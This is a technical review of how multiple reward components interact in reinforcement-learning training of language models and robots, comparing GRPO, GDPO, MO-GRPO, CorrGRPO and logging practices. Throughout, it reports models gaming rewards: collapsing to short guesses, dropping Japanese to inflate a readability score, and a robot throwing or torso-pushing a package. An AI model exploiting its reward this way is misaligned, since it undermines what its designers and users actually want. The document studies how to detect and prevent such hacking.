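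The format and length rewards also overlapped. After training with equal weights, their average scores were 94.36 and 94.18, and on AIME both were 93.44. The sum in effect rewarded finishing in time twice, a form of the double counting that Knox and colleagues look for in driving rewards. Without the length reward, a full attempt at an AMC problem would earn about 1.12, slightly more than the 1 earned by a neat guess.

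The length reward therefore validly measured staying within the limit, but adding it to the format reward increased the incentive to guess. This supports a narrower version of the second view, which is that two reasonable components can be harmful together because they measure nearly the same thing. Testing each component separately would not reveal the problem.

Other experiments give different results on how dangerous length rewards are. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy and length collapsed in all eight cases where the reward for wrong answers varied continuously with length. Both collapsed in only one of the six cases that rewarded brevity only on correct answers or used a simple threshold. The paper argues that thresholds are safe because they exert no steady pressure towards shorter answers.

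Li and colleagues' results count against that as a general rule, since their brevity reward was a simple threshold and the model's responses still collapsed to nine tokens. The threshold was 200 tokens, far below the untrained model's average of 497, so where the threshold is set probably matters as much as the shape of the reward.

The explanation that Lee and colleagues offer doesn't fit the reward formula printed for several of their runs. It assumes that longer wrong answers lose more reward, but the formula for a wrong answer of ℓ tokens is −β(1 − ℓ/L), where β is the size of the penalty and L is the token limit, so shorter wrong answers lose more. The collapses are still evidence that such rewards are risky.

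*DLER* (2025) attributes the problem to poor optimisation rather than to the length penalty. Its training method combines a simple cutoff for long answers with several changes to the algorithm. The method shortened outputs by over 70% and was more accurate than earlier methods.

### Whether correct answers become too rare

Lock-in requires more than a fall in accuracy. Once every rollout in a group earns the full format and length rewards, those rewards cancel out of the advantages, as they did in Prime Intellect's experiment. Only accuracy then distinguishes the rollouts, so it should regain its influence as long as some of them are correct.

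At step 40, 9% of rollouts were correct. If every rollout has the same independent 9% chance, the probability that a group of eight contains at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.91⁸ = 0.53

At step 35, when accuracy was 25.8%, the same calculation gives 0.91. The share of useful groups had therefore fallen, but the model could still learn from about half the groups. In a group with one correct answer and seven neat wrong ones, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38.

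*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to plan a training run. At a success rate of 18.3%, 80% of groups of eight give a signal, while at 0.08% almost none do. The explanation that lock-in comes from missing correct answers is therefore convincing for a model that almost never succeeds, but less so for one that succeeds 9% of the time.

The 53% figure assumes equal chances across problems, and it is the upper limit for any mixture of easy and hard problems with the same average accuracy. *Where Groups Split* (2026) cites earlier findings that many prompts stay solved or unsolved for a whole run. If the model solves 18% of the problems half the time and never solves the rest, its average accuracy is still 9%, but only about 18% of groups contain a correct answer.

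If the model has switched to guessing, many of its correct answers are lucky, and reinforcing them doesn't teach it to reason. A full attempt that runs out of space is heavily penalised. In a group with seven neat wrong answers, it scores 0 while the others each score 2, which gives it an advantage of −2.65. He et al. make the related point that a component close to its maximum still varies a little, and this variation can drown out the signal from one that is still being learned.

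A better version of the lock-in argument is that training removes long reasoning from the rollouts, rather than correct answers. Testing this would require recording how often long attempts occur and how often they succeed. Counting correct answers would not test it, and Yuan and colleagues report only that average length collapsed.

The lock-in may also have been incomplete. The finished model solved 72% of MATH-500, although accuracy was 9% at step 40. Either accuracy partly recovered later in training, or the training problems were much harder than those in MATH-500.

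### A small run in which both rewards improved

A small experiment in 2026 contradicted the experimenter's expectation that an easy reward would crowd out a harder one. The experimenter used GRPO, with groups of eight, to train the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct three times on 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K. One run rewarded only the format, another only the answer, and the third combined them with weights of 0.7 for the answer and 0.3 for the format.

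| Reward | Format, start to end | Accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 to 1.000 | 0.228 to 0.025 |
| Answer only | 0.390 to 0.062 | 0.258 to 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 to 0.838 | 0.258 to 0.325 |

Training on the answer reward alone made formatting worse, and training on the format reward alone reduced accuracy. Training on their sum improved both, and accuracy rose almost as much as it did with the answer reward alone. Adding the components therefore prevented the loss of accuracy that the format reward caused on its own.

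Accuracy in the combined run dipped to 0.223 at step 20, as format jumped to 0.645, then recovered to 0.268 by step 40. Someone who stopped at step 20 might have diagnosed the start of a collapse, although with only 50 test problems the dip could be chance.

The set-up was also more favourable than Yuan and colleagues' set-up. A correct answer always earned more than a wrong one in the right format, there was no length reward to penalise unfinished work a second time, and the problems were easier. The experimenter ran each version only once, so the result shows that a fixed sum can work, but not how often it does.

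### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues propose adaptive multi-reward projection, or AMRP, which recalculates the weights as training proceeds. It gives more weight to components that are low, unstable or not improving. For component i, let μᵢ be its smoothed average, σᵢ its smoothed standard deviation and Δᵢ the latest change in μᵢ. With μ̄ as the mean of all the averages, the three signals are

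shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(kₛ(μ̄ − μᵢ))

volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + λσᵢ/(μᵢ + ε)

progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−kₚΔᵢ)

Here softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive and rises with x. The constants kₛ, λ and kₚ set the strength of each signal, and ε prevents division by zero. The algorithm multiplies the signals to get Uᵢ = SᵢVᵢPᵢ, then scales the results so that the K weights average 1:

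wᵢ = K × Uᵢ / (U₁ + … + U_K)

As an invented example, suppose accuracy averages 0.3, format and length each average 0.9, and none of them is changing. If all three are yes-or-no scores and the constants have the values used for mathematics (5, 1 and 5), the weights become about 2.60 for accuracy and 0.20 for each of the others. A correct answer that fails the format and length checks then earns about 2.60, while a wrong answer that passes both earns about 0.40.

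Adaptive weights also change what the summed reward measures. In this example, the same behaviour would get an average total of 2.10 with equal weights and 1.14 with the new ones. An engineer therefore can't interpret a rise or fall in the training curve without recording the weights.

The method raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy to 60.72, compared with 37.53 for equal fixed weights and 55.92 before training. However, it scored about 24 points lower on format and 25 lower on length than the fixed weights did. On AIME, only 42.71% of answers had the right format, because many reached the token limit before finishing. Designers who need every answer to finish within the limit might not accept that trade-off.

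The large advantage over fixed weights held across the settings the team tried, with average accuracy between 54.45 and 60.72. The gain over the untrained model is less certain, since the two weakest settings scored below that model and the default setting scored highest. AIME has only 30 different problems, so each is worth more than 3 points on that test.

The evidence that all three signals are necessary is weak too. Removing the progress signal lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points. But smoothing makes that signal, Δᵢ, only a tenth of the gap between the latest batch and the running average, so even a gap of 0.2 changes the component's weight by only about 7%. Each setup was run once, so the drop in accuracy may be mostly noise.

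He et al. use a simpler rule that bases each component's weight on its standard deviation divided by its mean. In their tool-calling experiments, this improved overall accuracy over fixed weights by 0.1 to 1.0 points. There was no collapse to repair in these experiments, so adaptive weighting had less room to improve accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues also combined their method with other training algorithms. With GDPO, which normalises each component separately, adaptive weights raised accuracy from 52.54 to 57.24 but lowered format from 86.20 to 66.38 and length from 85.83 to 65.79. With PPO, accuracy rose from 54.34 to 57.79.

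The results for fixed weights are harder to reconcile with the second view. The same equal-weighted sum lowered accuracy by 18.4 points under GRPO, but only 3.4 under GDPO and 1.6 under PPO. The PPO model also learned less of the format, scoring 53.47, so it may have been further from collapse. GDPO's format score of 86.20 makes that explanation less likely. If addition alone were the cause, changing the algorithm should not have prevented most of the loss. However, normalising each component separately gave no such protection in Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, where Qwen3-4B solved 0.217 of the problems, compared with 0.220 under the ordinary sum.

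## Third view: the training algorithm changes the weights the designer chose

The third view is that the weights in the reward formula determine only part of each component's influence on training. The rest depends on how much the component's scores vary among answers to the same prompt. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, Qwen3-4B lost far less accuracy with the same reward when the algorithm normalised each component separately.

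### How variation sets influence

A reward component that gives every answer in a group the same score cancels out of the advantages, while one whose scores vary widely within the group can determine them almost entirely.

Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of component i within a group, and suppose the components are uncorrelated. The variance of the summed reward is then

Var(R) = w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ²

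The covariance of component i with the sum is wᵢσᵢ², because the other terms are unrelated to it. To get the advantage A, GRPO subtracts one constant from the sum and divides by another, and neither step changes a correlation. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

Corr(rᵢ, A) = wᵢσᵢ / √(w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)

The squares of these correlations add up to 1, so each square is that component's share of the variance in the advantage.

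If a reward adds two yes-or-no components with equal weights, and 5% of answers are correct while 50% have the right format, the components' variances are 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Correctness therefore accounts for about 16% of the total variance and format for 84%, and their correlations with the advantage are 0.40 and 0.92. The designer would have to weight correctness about 2.3 times as heavily as format to make the shares equal.

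The shares of the variance also change during training. If format rises to 95% while correctness stays at 5%, each accounts for half the variance. If format then reaches 99%, correctness accounts for 83%. Correctness has the least influence while the model is still learning the format.

### What the division by the spread does

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO divides every advantage in a group by the same number, so the relative weights within the group stay as the designer set them. The division therefore does not cause this imbalance. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division, has the same correlations.

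But the division does change the weights between prompts. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1. On a hard problem, no answer is correct and half are brief, so the totals differ by 0.1. On another problem, every answer is equally brief and half are correct, so the totals differ by 0.9. GRPO rescales both groups to the same spread, so brevity on the first problem counts as much as correctness on the second.

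| Method | Advantages when only correctness varies | Advantages when only brevity varies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±1 | ±1 |
| Dr. GRPO | ±0.45 | ±0.05 |
| Each component normalised, then weighted | ±0.9 | ±0.1 |

GRPO removes the nine-to-one preference for correctness, which matters most for a weak model. At a success rate of 5%, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and in those groups the model trains on the minor components at full strength. Li and colleagues attributed a collapse in correctness under these same weights to GRPO's rescaling, and the arithmetic shows how that could happen.

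### Readable translations in the wrong language

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of the correlation formula that allows for correlated components. As a remedy, it normalises each component within the group and then adds the results. With K uncorrelated components, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its scale. The proof assumes very large groups.

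The team first tried the method on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 50 options with random payoffs. Three rewards measured each option's value with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. To make the task harder, the researchers subtracted a tenth of the noisiest reward from the second one. In five runs, GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. Because the same option has the highest expected payoff under every reward, the test shows that noise can obscure useful information but doesn't show one goal displacing another.

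The translation experiments did involve a conflict. The team trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards: BLEURT, which measures accuracy, and jReadability, which scores how easy the Japanese is to read. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores during training. GPT-4o-mini then compared the translations with those of the untrained model. Its judgments were not used in training.

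| Model and method | BLEURT | jReadability | Sum of the two | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina2.2-3B, untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina2.2-3B, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina2.2-3B, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |

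The Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it reworded the English sentence, which earned 0.99 for readability.

GRPO reached the highest sum on all three models, including Qwen2.5-3B, so it was the better algorithm for maximising the reward as written. MO-GRPO gave better translations because it balanced the two scores differently, and a designer might have reached the same balance by changing the weights.

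Two further experiments support that reading. In one, the team measured each reward's mean and variance once, on older data, and used those fixed values throughout training. Neither this version nor MO-GRPO exploited the readability score, so setting a sensible scale seems to matter more than recalculating it for every group.

The other experiment tested translation into Chinese. After GRPO, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. The researchers then repaired the readability reward by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language. This reduced GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its translations 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2%. MO-GRPO had scored 71.7% without the repair. Fixing the faulty component worked as well as changing the algorithm, which the first view would predict.

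In an instruction-following task, Qwen was trained on two rewards, one from a reward model that favours long answers and one for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both close to their starting values, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues argue that staying near the starting model is the right behaviour when two important rewards conflict. But scores can also look balanced because a method hardly changes the model, and this experiment had no separate measure of quality to show which explanation was correct.

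### Normalising before adding

*GDPO*, from a team at NVIDIA, reaches nearly the same method by a different argument. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (The paper's standard deviation divides by n − 1. Dividing by n gives ±1.) Yet a rollout that earns both rewards when the other earns neither arguably should get a larger advantage than one that is ahead by a single reward.

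GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them together. Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.7071, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.4142. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

The method can also separate answers with equal totals. Yuan and colleagues call the failure to do so profile aliasing. The next table shows the calculation for two invented groups of eight answers, using the standard deviation that divides by n and leaving out the batch step. Each group has exactly one answer that is correct but badly formatted.

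| Group | Answer | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 4 well formatted | Correct, badly formatted | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| 1 correct, 4 well formatted | Wrong, well formatted | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| 4 correct, 7 well formatted | Correct, badly formatted | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| 4 correct, 7 well formatted | Wrong, well formatted | −0.77 | −0.62 |

Separate normalisation favours the correct answer in the first group, as a designer would want. In the second group, it penalises the correct answer far more than the wrong ones because a formatting failure is now the rare event. The method amplifies whatever is rare in the group, which is often correctness early in training but may be something trivial later.

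GDPO also leaves some rollouts with equal totals tied. In the paper's example, two rollouts earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, so each totals 1. The two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel and every advantage is 0, although the paper says that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. The same happens whenever two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards have the same total in every rollout.

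### Results for tools, mathematics and code

The NVIDIA team compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. All figures are percentages.

| Task and model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
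| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Over 4,000 tokens | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| CodeContests, two rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| CodeContests, three rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| CodeContests, three rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Code that fails to run | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

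The tool-calling results are averages over five runs. In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO beat GRPO on AIME with all three models, but each model still scored below its untrained version. On easier tests, the two methods were often within a point of each other. In coding, GDPO no longer passed more tests than GRPO when the team added a third reward for code that runs without errors, though it kept answers shorter and produced fewer failures.

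The team also tried GRPO without the division on the tool-calling task. Accuracy was 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO's, but the model never learned the format and scored 0% on it. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, as in He and colleagues' tool-calling runs. With the division, groups whose responses differed only in format still produced full-sized advantages, which may be why the format reward still had an effect despite its smaller range. If so, the rescaling that overrode the designer's weights in the brevity example was useful here.

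In the training curves for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness began to fall again under GRPO and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply, while both measures continued to improve under GDPO.

The paper attributes GRPO's decline to inaccurate advantages. But by then nearly every answer met the length limit, so only correctness varied in most groups. GRPO and GDPO give such groups the same advantages, apart from the batch step. They differ mainly in groups with an occasional overlong answer. If one answer in 16 is too long, GDPO gives it an advantage of −3.87 for length alone, which would explain its tighter control of the longest answers. It is less clear why correctness fell under GRPO. The variance formula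 can't explain it, because a reward component that has stopped varying has no influence.

### Correct answers with negative advantages

An unbalanced sum of rewards can also push the model away from a right answer. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *GDEPO* for theorem proving, where the program Lean checks whether each proof is valid. Their reward is the equally weighted sum of three scores, each between −1 and 1, for validity, low repetition and short length.

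In an invented example, a valid but long and repetitive proof scores 1 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.4, and three short failed attempts each score −1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.8. The group's mean is 0.5, so the valid proof gets a normalised advantage of −1.73 and each failure gets +0.58. Training then makes the only valid proof less likely.

Yan and colleagues state that some correct answer gets a negative advantage exactly when the correct answers' average total is below the group's average. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. If two correct answers total 2 and 1 and two wrong ones total 1 and 0.5, the correct answers have the higher average, but the one that totals 1 is below the group mean of 1.125. Negative advantages for correct answers are therefore more common than the paper's condition implies. They can be harmless, since a designer may want training to favour the better of two valid proofs.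 They are harmful when training reinforces failed attempts in the same group instead.

In their remedy, only whether Lean accepts the proof determines the sign of the advantage. The algorithm rescales the other scores within the group to a number S between 0 and 1, then gives a valid proof an advantage of S and a failed one −(1 − S). It switches back to ordinary GRPO above a set success rate. This prevents updates in the wrong direction, but a valid proof with the lowest S in its group gets an advantage of 0. In the invented example, the valid proof has S = 0 and the failures have S = 1, so all four advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from its only valid proof.

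Averaged over ten runs, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 27 of the 644 university-level competition problems in PutnamBench. Adding the repetition and length rewards cut this to 24, but when Lean determined the sign, the model solved 31. On MathOlympiadBench, the model trained with the new method solved 62 problems, against 61 for GRPO with validity as the only reward, and its answers were 46% shorter. Some of the gain may come from the data, because each method used the training mix that suited it best, and 30% of the problems in the new method's mix were very hard, compared with 20% for both GRPO versions.

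### When components move together

The simple variance formula assumes uncorrelated components, but the components of real rewards are often correlated. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics run, format and length ended up measuring almost the same thing. Suppose two components are perfectly correlated and accuracy is unrelated to either. After separate normalisation with equal weights, the two correlated components act as one score counted twice, which has four times the variance of accuracy. Accuracy then supplies 20% of the variance, instead of the third it would supply if all three components were uncorrelated.

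Hu and colleagues note that the variance of a sum is the total of all the covariances between its components, including each component's own variance. When components rise and fall together, this total grows and GRPO's advantages shrink. But a component with a large range can dominate the total. In one of their examples, one reward accounts for 91% of the total despite being only weakly related to the other two.

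Their method, CorrGRPO, replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale, and divides the centred sum by the square root of their total. This changes how much each prompt counts, but not which answers in a group training favours over others, because the divisor is still the same for the whole group. When only one component varies, the divisor is 1, so a brevity reward with a weight of 0.1 produces advantages of ±0.05, as in Dr. GRPO.

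The team trained programming models of four sizes on a sum of seven rewards and averaged the share of problems solved over four tests. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 47.3% with GRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 51.5% with CorrGRPO. At the three smaller sizes, separate normalisation made little difference, as GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 points of each other. CorrGRPO led both by 0.8 to 2.2 points at those sizes. The main experiments leave out Dr. GRPO, so they don't show whether the correlations matter or whether it is enough to stop dividing by the spread. Hu and colleagues also describe RDPO, which addresses double counting more directly by removing the overlap between correlated rewards before adding them.

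Balancing the influence of reward components is of limited use if the components are poor. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) trained models without answer keys, using two rewards based on the model's own behaviour, namely how many of its sampled answers agreed and how confident it was in its wording. When the team added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much effect on the update as the agreement reward, and accuracy suffered. Normalising them separately corrected this, but the model still degenerated around step 240. Training remained stable to the end, at step 340, only after the team added a penalty on the small share of tokens that contributed most to making the model's output uniform.

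### Four failed runs with a search agent

Verma reports that separate normalisation failed outright. The task was to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns, and the reward had five components: overlap with the reference answer, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Verma's method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, is also abbreviated GDPO. He distinguishes it from NVIDIA's GDPO, but the central step in both is to normalise each component within the group and then combine them.

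| Run | Variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five components | Failed, with no best score recorded |
| G2 | Components for search strategy | Unstable, then crashed |
| G3 | Gated strategy components | Ran out of memory around step 213 without learning |
| G4 | Components based on marginal usefulness within a budget | No learning by about step 250 |

None of them beat an earlier run that used a single gated sum. Verma gives two reasons. First, the components were correlated, because a thorough search tends to improve the answer and its grounding but also raises the cost. Once cost is normalised to the same scale as correctness, the two push the update in opposing directions with similar strength, leaving it without a clear direction. Second, the gate already tied the behaviour scores to correctness, so normalising them separately only diluted the correctness signal. The variance formula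 supports the second reason. With five uncorrelated components and equal weights, correctness supplies only 20% of the variance, however large its share was in the original sum.

Correlation alone is a weaker explanation. Answer quality and grounding rise together, so their advantages reinforce each other, and their conflict with cost also exists when the rewards are simply added. Normalising the rewards separately changes how much cost counts, but a smaller weight on cost after normalising could reverse that. One of the four runs crashed, another ran out of memory, and the successful run also used a separate method to keep the model's outputs varied, yet Verma calls the four a clean negative result. A cleaner test would keep the gate and that method in place and change only whether the rewards are added before or after they are normalised.

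## What separate logs of each component show, and what they cannot show

Whether a designer could detect the decline from the reward's own records depends on which view is right. If Yuan and colleagues are right that sound components fail only when added together, one of those components measures whatever is falling, and a separate log of it would show the decline. If every component is a flawed proxy, all of them can rise while the outcome falls. If the third view is right, the log needs each component's spread within a group as well as its average. The log should also show which rollouts received the secondary rewards, because failed attempts may have earned most of them.

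Logging each component separately takes little extra work. The trainer already calculates every component for every rollout before adding them up, so an engineer only has to save the values.

### What to record

TRL is Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models. Its documentation page *GRPO Trainer* lists the metrics that version 0.22.1 records. The table compares that list with what a full component log would contain.

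| Record | What it helps to find | In TRL's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean and spread of each component | A component that is falling, or one that has reached its maximum | Yes |
| Weighted contribution of each component | Which components produced a rise in the total | No, but the mean times the weight gives it |
| Each component's share of the variance in the advantage | Which component the updates follow | No |
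| Frequency of each whole reward profile | Whether high totals go to the answers the designers want | No |
| Correlations between components | Components that conflict or measure the same thing | No |
| Response length and share of answers cut off | Answers that shrink, or that run out of space | Yes |
| Share of samples whose group has no spread in its totals | Prompts that teach the model nothing | Yes |
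| Text of rollouts with the highest and lowest totals | Exploits that no component detects | No |

TRL also records the KL divergence from the starting model, but only if the user turns on the KL penalty, which is off by default.

The share of the variance needs a formula that still works when components are correlated. Within a group, component i's share is

Cov(wᵢrᵢ, R) / Var(R)

The shares add up to 1, and for uncorrelated components they match the variance formula from the third view. If the share for correctness is negative, correct answers in the group have a lower average total reward than wrong ones, so the update tends to favour wrong answers.

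The variances must be calculated within each group, but the logged spread of a component may be calculated across groups. According to its documentation, Swift, another training library, calculates each component's spread across all completions, but calculates the total's spread within each group first. Suppose a model always solves half its prompts and never solves the other half. Across all completions, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible for a yes-or-no score. Within every group it has no spread, so it has no effect on the advantages. An engineer who put the logged 0.5 into the variance formula would wrongly conclude that correctness had a strong influence on training.

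### Two models with the same averages

In this invented example, two models each answer one problem 100 times. Every answer scores 1 or 0 on each of correctness, format and brevity, and each component has a weight of 1.

| Profile (correct, format, brief) | Total | Answers from model A | Answers from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 25 | 25 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
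| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Both models average 0.5 on every component, with the same spread. Their totals also have the same distribution, with 25 answers at each value from 0 to 3. All the reward metrics in TRL's list would be identical for the two models.

But training would affect the two models differently. GRPO gives an answer that totals 2 an advantage of +0.45 and one that totals 1 an advantage of −0.45. For model A, that reinforces correct answers and discourages wrong ones, while for model B it reinforces neat wrong answers and discourages correct ones that are long and badly formatted.

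The correlations also distinguish the two models. In model A's answers, correctness and format always agree, while in model B's, format and brevity always agree and correctness is unrelated to either. Correctness accounts for 40% of the variance in the advantage for model A and 20% for model B.

Counting profiles is easy when there are few components. Three yes-or-no components have eight possible profiles, and six have 64. An engineer first has to sort graded scores into bands, such as low, medium and high.

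### Tools for training robots

Rewards for robots often have many terms, which the simulator scores at every time step. The Isaac Sim reference for Isaac Lab, a framework for training robots, lists a RewardManager class that computes the reward signals. neverorfrog's *task layer*, a set of notes on a similar framework called mjlab, shows the code for such a manager. The manager multiplies each term's score by its weight and the length of the time step, then adds the result to the total reward and to a running sum for that term, which it keeps for logging.

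The running sums record each term's weighted contribution, not its raw score. If a term scores 0.8 with a weight of 2 in a simulation running at 50 steps per second, it adds 0.8 × 2 / 50 = 0.032 at each step. Changing the weight makes the term's curve jump even if the robot behaves exactly as before. The code also skips any term with a weight of zero, so an engineer can't use a zero weight to log a term without rewarding it.

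mujocolab's *Metrics* describes a separate manager in mjlab that records quantities such as tracking error, contact forces and energy use beside the reward curves, without giving them any weight or influence on training. According to mujocolab, multiplying rewards by the length of the time step keeps the expected total reward for an attempt the same whether the simulation runs at 50 or 200 steps per second, which makes curves from different set-ups easier to compare.

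By default, other tools record less about the components. The PyTorch documentation describes one that sums a single reward over each attempt unless users name more. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the guide to another training framework, recommends watching the success rate, which it calls the truest measure of task performance. It warns that the logged step reward is hard to interpret as real performance because the framework divides it by the length of the attempt.

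### Keeping the rollouts themselves

Verma recommends saving a record of each rollout, with its full text, tool calls, total reward and component scores. The record should also flag answers that were too long or that the program could not parse, and include the version of the reward code, so an engineer who changes the reward can re-score old rollouts without running the model again. Because the files grow large, Verma suggests keeping every rollout from evaluations but, if necessary, only a sample from training. In veRL, another training library, the reward function often receives only the model's text and the reference answer, so it must extract the tool calls from the text.

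An engineer can then check behaviour that the summed reward doesn't measure, such as whether a search agent looked anything up or guessed. Verma also suggests watching for changes that a good reward shouldn't cause, including longer responses and sudden increases in the use of particular words. A count of every word would have detected the word "silver" that Prime Intellect planted, even if nobody knew which word to look for.

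The number of rollouts to read depends on how common the fault is. In a random sample of 50, the chance of seeing at least one example is over 99% if the fault occurs in one rollout in 10, but only 64% if it occurs in one in 50. Successful exploits tend to have high total rewards, so also reading the highest-scoring rollouts improves the chance of finding one.

Verma's guide to interpreting a flat or rising reward uses the reward together with the share of groups with no spread and accuracy on a held-out evaluation. If the reward is flat but most groups still have a spread, the reward curve may be lagging behind what the model has learned. Verma saw lags of roughly 50 to 100 steps, though they may differ in other set-ups. If most groups have no spread and held-out accuracy is flat, the model has little to learn from. Verma diagnoses reward hacking when the reward climbs while held-out accuracy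 falls, which requires a measurement separate from the reward.

### Component records as feedback for repairing a reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that component records are useful. The team used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and wrote 16 candidate rewards. The team trained an agent on each and selected the best using a separate task score. GPT-4 then received feedback on that candidate and wrote 16 more. Each search had five such rounds.

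Every reward function had to return the total reward and a named score for each component. One version for turning an object in a robot hand listed a rotation reward, a reward for keeping the fingertips close to the object, and a penalty based on spinning speed. The feedback gave every component's value and the task score at several points during training. Ma and colleagues argue that the task score alone can't explain why a reward failed, and that the same reward can work differently under different training algorithms.

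To test this, they removed the component values from the feedback and left only the task score. Across nine robot tasks, the average normalised score fell by 28.6%, and much further on the more complex tasks. A normalised score of 0 matches training on the task score alone, and 1 matches training on an expert's hand-written reward.

The experiment shows that component records help repair a reward when a separate measure of the outcome is also available. No version of Eureka received the component values without the task score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the records alone can reveal a decline.

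The spinning penalty also shows how a component's curve can mislead. In the printed code, the penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5, jumps to nearly its maximum just above that, and then shrinks as the object spins faster. At a speed of 1.5 it is less than 1% of its maximum. If the logged penalty drops to zero, the object may have slowed down or may be spinning very fast. An engineer would have to plot the speed itself, or watch the robot, to tell which.

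### Adding a view of the behaviour

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that different failures look the same in numerical feedback. Their system, RDA, adds a model that can interpret video. RDA splits an instruction into subtasks, trains agents on several candidate rewards, and evaluates recordings of the results. It gives each subtask a score from 0 to 1 and a written explanation, which it uses to revise the reward.

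The team compared RDA with Eureka, using GPT-5 and the same computing budget for both. Success is the benchmark's test of whether the robot reached the goal. Alignment is GPT-4.1's rating of how well videos of the robot match the instruction, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Tasks | Reward design | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
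| 12 tabletop tasks | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Hand-written | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the tabletop tasks, numerical feedback did almost as well as video. The difference was larger on the humanoid tasks, where robots could reach the goal in ways that broke the instruction. When told to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target, Eureka's robot threw the package. RDA's robot was delivering the package every time within two rounds, but its alignment started at 0.30 because it leaned on the package with its torso. By the fifth round, its alignment had reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

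Lee and colleagues' own example suggests that part of this fault was visible in the component records. The written analysis of the leaning robot cites a hand-contact reward of only 0.14 at one moment and 0.25 at another. The video showed why the contact was weak. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact score of whichever hand had less contact, so pushing with the torso earned little reward.

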